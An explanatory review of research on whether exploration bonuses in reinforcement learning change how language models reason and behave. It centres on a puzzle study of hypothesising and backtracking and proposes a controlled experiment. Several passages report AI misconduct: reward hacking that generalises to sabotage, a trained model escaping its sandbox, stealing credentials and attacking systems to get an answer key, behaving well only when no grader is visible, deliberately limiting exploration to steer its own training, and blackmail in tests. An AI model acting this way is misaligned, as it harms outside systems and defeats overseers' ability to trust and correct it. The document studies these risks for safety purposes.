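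Researchers have measured how exploration bonuses affect accuracy and variety much more often than how they affect conduct. The most direct evidence comes from *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), in which Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues counted how often a model proposed and abandoned ideas after training with and without a novelty bonus.

### How a rewarded act could become a disposition

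A training update carries no information about why a model did something. If a model writes "Wait, that can't be right", changes its method and reaches the correct answer, the update makes every token in that response more likely. Several tendencies could have produced those tokens. The model might check its results, change methods when it is stuck, or write "Wait" a lot in mathematics. Training can favour one of these tendencies over the others only if they earn different rewards on some training problems. On an unfamiliar task, they can lead to very different behaviour.

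The model might also have learned to represent the grader and adjust its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards, which researchers at OpenAI call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model might explore only in situations that look like tests. The definition covers models that value approval for its own sake and models that use it to protect some other goal, and the two could look the same throughout training.

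The table lists the act that each incentive reinforces, dispositions that the act might become, and the evidence. The dispositions are hypotheses.

| Incentive | Act it reinforces | Possible disposition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Keeping several next tokens probable | Staying open to alternatives, or failing to commit | With a constant bonus, Shen's model wrote longer answers with repeated reasoning |
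| Perplexity bonus | Giving answers that a model finds improbable | Questioning a first approach, or preferring odd answers | Maniparambil and colleagues found more hypothesising and backtracking on mathematics |
| Rarity bonus | Giving answers unlike the model's others | Looking for another method, or being different for its own sake | Uniqueness-Aware RL found more known methods on 4 of 20 problems, but a word-based bonus led a model to switch languages |
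| Interestingness judge | Practising tasks that a language model finds interesting | Choosing worthwhile problems, or copying the judge's taste | OMNI's agents learned more tasks, but they were small game and robot agents |
| Self-set problems | Writing problems that the solver often fails | Seeking challenges, or making things needlessly complicated | Absolute Zero's proposer wrote convoluted programs, and one model wrote about outsmarting humans, partly because of its prompt |

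Only the perplexity row has evidence of a change in how a language model reasons on a subject outside its reward training.

### A bonus that restored hypothesising and backtracking

Maniparambil and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning on puzzles would make a model better at mathematics. They started with OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an open 7-billion-parameter model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. They trained it on worked solutions that a DeepSeek reasoning model had written for four kinds of grid puzzle and a program had checked.

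They then trained two copies of that model on puzzles with reinforcement learning, one with a novelty bonus and one without. Both runs used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that limits updates per answer rather than per token. Neither stage included mathematics problems, so changes in how the model did mathematics had to come from the puzzles.

The bonus compares the correct rollouts for a puzzle with one another:

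$$R = R_{\text{base}} + 0.1 \times \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma},\,-2,\,2\right)$$

Here $R_{\text{base}}$ is the ordinary reward, and $s$ is the average surprisal of the 100 most surprising tokens in the answer, computed with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $s$ over the correct rollouts, and the clip function keeps the result between −2 and 2. If four correct rollouts have $s$ values of 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.7, their bonuses are about −0.09, −0.06, −0.02 and +0.17. Incorrect rollouts get no bonus.

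CDE's perplexity bonus uses the current model's probabilities, so what counts as surprising changes as the model learns. The frozen copy keeps it fixed. CDE also averages over every token, which Maniparambil and colleagues found uninformative for answers of about 25,000 tokens, because most of the tokens are predictable whatever approach the answer takes. They calculated that a bonus based on the full average would be only about 0.005, but they left out the division by $\sigma$, which keeps the bonus roughly the same size however little the scores differ. A better reason for using the top 100 tokens is that tiny differences in the full average may be mostly noise.

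The group split each solution into passages of 80 to 250 tokens, and a small classifier labelled each passage as one of nine kinds of step, such as computing, checking, hypothesising (making a tentative claim to test) or backtracking (rejecting an approach and returning to an earlier point). The table gives averages per attempt on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems, with 32 attempts at each. An execution run is an unbroken series of setup, computing and checking steps, and the table gives the average length of the longest run in each attempt.

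| Model | Hypotheses | Backtracks | Longest execution run | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.4 | 1.5% | 16.0% |
| After worked puzzle solutions | 2.02 | 0.41 | 3.2 | 2.7% | 23.0% |
| Then reinforcement learning, no bonus | 0.59 | 0.08 | 6.6 | 2.8% | 29.0% |
| Then reinforcement learning with the bonus | 1.20 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 3.2% | 36.0% |

The model picked up hypothesising and backtracking from the worked solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning then cut hypothesising by 70% and backtracking by 80%, while the model's execution runs doubled in length. With the bonus, backtracking stayed at its earlier rate and hypothesising fell to about 60% of its earlier rate. The same pattern appeared on an easier set of olympiad problems and on the 2025 AIME.

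On the training puzzles, ordinary reinforcement learning cut both kinds of step by 95% to 98% within 20 training steps, as the model solved more puzzles. The researchers think training makes the model try alternatives less often because doing so rarely changes the outcome once the first approach is usually right. On hard mathematics the first approach often fails, but by then the model has lost much of its habit of trying another.

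One example problem is to find the minimum of an expression in three variables. A solution from the model trained without the bonus derived a lower bound of 480, noted that the conditions for reaching it contradicted each other, and gave 480 anyway. Six of that model's 32 attempts gave this answer. One attempt from the model trained with the bonus guessed that the three variables were equal, which gives 784, then checked the guess, found it wrong, and reached the correct answer of about 482. For someone relying on an assistant, the important difference is that the second model acted on a problem it had noticed.

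### How much the study shows about dispositions

The seven-point gain in pass@32 may be due to chance. Both models solved 20 of the problems, and neither solved 55. Of the other 25, the model trained with the bonus solved 16 and the other model solved 9. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time.

The bonus run produced 104 correct answers in 3,200 attempts and the ordinary run 91, which means that many of the solved problems depend on one or two lucky attempts. If a model solves a problem once in 32 attempts on average, it has a 36% chance of failing all 32 attempts in any given set. Pass@32 rose by 1.3 points on one of the other two tests and fell by 2.0 on the other. The scores also come from the best step of each run, which favours lucky results.

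The changes in behaviour are much larger than the changes in accuracy and appear on all three tests, so they are probably real for these two runs. It is less clear whether they caused the extra successes. The researchers looked for short sequences of steps that include both hypothesising and backtracking. On the 16 problems that only the bonus model solved, 3 of its 24 successful attempts contained such a sequence, compared with 8 of 488 failed ones. The rate is about eight times as high among the successes, but 21 of the 24 successes had no such sequence.

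A backtrack also doesn't always involve a new idea. In a geometry problem about a tetrahedron, the bonus model computed an angle and then backtracked three times. It recalculated the same value in two other coordinate systems and reread the problem. It gave the correct answer because it decided that the angle between two lines is by convention the acute one. Fourteen of the other model's 32 attempts reported the obtuse angle. The backtracking could be a habit of double-checking, or a habit of starting again that happened to give the model time to think of the convention.

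The classifier may also be reacting partly to wording. The software that divides solutions into passages looks for phrases such as "Suppose", "Wait" and "Going back", and the classifier learned its labels from other language models' judgements. Its F1 score against those judgements, averaged over the nine labels, was 0.80 out of a possible 1. The bonus formula doesn't refer to hypothesising, so the bonus might have preserved a writing style in which hypotheses are common.

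The bonus lowered the model's average solve rate over the four kinds of puzzle from 63.8% to 56.8%. On Bridges, the model solved 46.0% of puzzles on one attempt with the bonus and 79.5% without it. On Pattern, it did better with the bonus, at 66.7% against 53.5%. A model that keeps considering alternatives may be slower to master a task where one method works.

The group tried other incentives in trial runs that used less compute, with two kinds of puzzle and shorter answers. An entropy bonus and the novelty bonus both reached a pass@32 of 28.0% on OlymMATH-Hard, but the entropy run peaked at step 5 and then got worse, while the novelty run stayed stable through step 20. Two methods that added entropy to the advantage reached only 17.0% and 14.0%. These trials compare accuracy, so they don't show whether an entropy bonus would also have preserved backtracking.

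### Would such habits last?

Annealing a novelty bonus to zero stops further rewards but does not reverse the updates the bonus has already caused. If those updates made backtracking more likely, it stays more likely until later training changes it.

However, the habits that a bonus teaches may well change if training continues after the bonus ends. In the puzzle study, 20 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning removed nearly all the hypothesising and backtracking that the model had learned from worked solutions. CDE was most accurate when its bonus ended early and training continued without it, so the best schedule for accuracy may be the worst for preserving habits. Maniparambil and colleagues kept their bonus weight constant at 0.1, so their results come from a model whose bonus was still active.

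Other evidence suggests that some trained tendencies survive reinforcement learning. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Anthropic's model Claude on documents about its intended character and on stories about AI systems behaving well. This improved the models' behaviour, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that exploits of flawed rewards were in several cases more persistent when learned through reinforcement learning than from another model's examples, and that their transfer to other tasks was structured but limited.

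Whether a habit lasts probably depends on whether later training discourages it. Ordinary puzzle training discouraged backtracking because it took effort without improving the score. Ordinary training may not discourage good conduct in ethical dilemmas, which seldom come up in mathematics or code.

### What cheating in training shows about generalisation

Research on reward hacking gives the strongest reason to take side effects seriously. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks from the company's real training environments also became more willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. The researchers had first trained the model on documents describing the cheats, which made cheating more likely than in an ordinary run.

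In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) later trained a model as large as Anthropic's Opus models on 80 of the company's own environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox (the isolated computer it was supposed to stay in), stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. However, the trained model appeared aligned in tests with no obvious grader and no rewarded way to misbehave.

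This result supports both sides of the argument about exploration bonuses. Rewards for completing tasks produced serious misconduct that nobody had asked for, so a reward can affect behaviour well beyond the act it rewards. But the misconduct appeared mainly where the model could expect a score. If an exploration bonus generalised in the same way, a model might explore eagerly in tests and very little in a conversation with a user.

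Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking is a plausible risk factor behind recent incidents in which AI agents attacked real systems. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how an automated scorer worked. The investigation's core findings do not link the attack to exploration bonuses.

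Rewarding unusual correct answers also differs from rewarding cheating. A model that overwrites a test file is usually doing something its training text describes as dishonest, and the update may strengthen whatever the model associates with dishonesty. In Anthropic's 2025 work, telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the wider misconduct, which supports this reading. Solving an equation by a rare method breaks no rule and has no association with dishonesty.

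The comparison is closer when a model learns to game the bonus, as MERCI's and DARLING's models did. Their tricks are small examples of reward hacking, so filters that remove them may protect a model's conduct as well as its accuracy, although nobody has tested this. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exploration Hacking* that a capable model might also deliberately limit its exploration to influence how training changes it.

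### Are the bonuses too small to matter?

The bonuses are small, capped and temporary, but their small size is less reassuring than it seems. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the size of a bonus when every rollout is correct or every rollout is wrong. If a trainer combined that formula with the puzzle study's bonus, which changes a reward by at most 0.2, novelty alone would determine the update on every problem the model has mastered. Capping the bonus does not prevent this, but MERCI's cap on the advantage does.

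A better reason to expect little effect is that the training tasks are narrow. Most of the bonuses come from experiments on mathematics, where each problem has one correct answer and the model can't ask anyone questions or open files. A habit of trying another algebraic method may never affect how the model handles a request to book a flight. The puzzle study did find transfer from puzzles to mathematics, but both are reasoning tasks with checkable answers, and the model had already learned from worked solutions to form hypotheses, a habit the bonus then preserved.

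There is little evidence from more assistant-like training. The experiments with COPO and with Sun and colleagues' curiosity reward measured only the quality or variety of replies. On summaries, the curiosity reward recovered more variety in wording than in meaning, which is consistent with the suspicion that such rewards mostly teach a model to phrase things differently.

The published results for CDE, MERCI, IMAGINE, COPO, Sun and colleagues' method and the puzzle study include no tests of misalignment, honesty or unrequested investigation after training with the bonus. Such tests may exist elsewhere, but these results can't show whether the bonus causes a lasting change. CDE's finding on calibration collapse comes closest to honesty because it concerns whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the model tells a user when it is unsure.

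### Training curiosity as a trait

Developers who want a curious assistant can also train curiosity directly as part of its character. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* lists curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness among the traits the company wanted to give Claude, and reports that the company began using character training with Claude 3.

*Claude's Character* (2024) describes a procedure in which the model first writes messages a user might send that are relevant to a trait. The model then writes several replies to each message with the desired traits in view, and ranks them by how well they match. A preference model learns from these rankings and guides further training, without human ratings. The procedure aims to shift the model's general behaviour toward the traits without making them strict rules. Anthropic says that *Claude's Constitution*, its detailed account of the values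 and behaviour it intends for Claude, now plays a crucial role in training.

Researchers outside the large companies can try a similar process. *Open Character Training* (2025) applied it to three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, with 11 characters. For each character, the researchers wrote a short constitution by hand, generated pairs of better and worse replies for preference training, and then trained the model on text in which it reflected on its character.

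Character training and exploration bonuses have almost opposite weaknesses. A model that ranks its own replies for curiosity can favour replies that sound curious. If a user asks why their bread won't rise, it might rank "What a fascinating question!" highly, although asking about the kitchen's temperature would be more useful. An exploration bonus does not depend on how curious a reply sounds and can reinforce real changes of approach, but it does not specify what exploration is for or when to stop. A written description of character can include limits, such as asking before opening someone's private files.

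Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues suggest why a description may matter. The researchers tested models in fictional situations that tempted them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted similar temptations reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave the assistant's reasons, based on its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well. Training on documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

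An exploration bonus is more like the first of these methods, since it rewards an act without giving a reason for it. Kutasov and colleagues mostly trained on written examples but report similar effects with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. Their tests concern misconduct, though, and curiosity may respond differently. Engländer and colleagues also failed in three attempts to teach an agent curiosity about its surroundings through examples alone.

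Character training could supply the purpose and limits, while a bonus keeps alternative approaches from disappearing during reinforcement learning. Nobody appears to have compared the two methods directly. A comparison would need to include a model trained with neither, because that model may sound curious anyway. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, human-like behaviour is the default in AI assistants.

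### An experiment to settle the question

The experiment needs four groups of models that start from the same open assistant. All four go through reinforcement learning on the same mathematics and coding problems for the same number of steps.

| Group | Treatment | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Reward for correct answers only | What reinforcement learning does by itself |
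| Novelty bonus | Perplexity bonus on correct answers for the first two thirds of training, then none | The effect of rewarding novelty |
| Shuffled bonus | The same bonuses, assigned at random among the correct answers to each problem | The effect of a noisier reward |
| Character | Training in curiosity as a trait, then reward for correct answers only | The effect of training the trait directly |

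The shuffled group matters because any extra term adds noise to the rewards, and noise alone could slow the loss of entropy and leave the model's outputs more varied. If both bonus groups changed in the same way, novelty would not be the cause.

Every model then goes through the same general assistant training, since developers rarely release a model straight from mathematics training. The researchers test each model when the bonus ends, after the period without it, and after the assistant training. These tests show whether a disposition forms, whether ordinary reinforcement learning removes it, and whether it would reach users.

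The tests should cover tasks unlike training:

1. **Changing approach.** Give the model planning, diagnosis and writing tasks in which the obvious first approach fails. Have another model paraphrase the solutions to remove phrases such as "Wait", then ask judges who don't know the groups to count real changes of approach.
2. **Investigating when allowed.** Use the three-command device from the tests of curiosity, on which a model with an interest in learning should prefer the informative command.
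3. **Investigating without being asked.** Give the model office and coding tasks in folders that also contain a relevant error and an irrelevant private file. Reporting the error counts as useful initiative, and opening the private file counts as overreach.
4. **Honesty.** Ask questions on which the model's own reasoning turns up a contradiction, as in the problem with the false minimum of 480, and check whether the answer mentions it.
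5. **Misconduct.** Run standard misalignment tests with and without an obvious grader, since Qi and colleagues' model misbehaved mainly when one was present.

The misconduct tests should include a task with no permitted solution. After its models broke into real organisations' systems, Anthropic reported that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe, and it added such a task to its tests.

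The number of training runs matters more than the number of test tasks. Suppose ordinary models open the private file in 5% of tasks. Detecting a rise to 10% would take about 430 tasks per group if every model in a group behaved identically. But if runs within a group vary with a standard deviation of two percentage points, five runs per group give a standard error of about 1.3 points for the difference between groups, which is enough to detect a five-point change but not a two-point one.

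If the novelty group opened more private files than the shuffled group at all three checkpoints, exploration rewards would have left a lasting and unwelcome disposition. If the difference disappeared during the period without a bonus, annealing would be an effective safeguard. The best result for trainers would be more changes of approach without more overreach. If no group differed from the ordinary one, the bonuses would probably be harmless at this scale, but a larger model trained on tools and computer tasks could still respond differently.

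Each reinforcement-learning run in the puzzle study took about 560 GPU-hours, so 20 similar runs would take roughly 11,000 GPU-hours before any testing. Repeating the experiment with a larger model would take considerably more compute, but the results would be more useful because most people use assistants far larger than 7 billion parameters.
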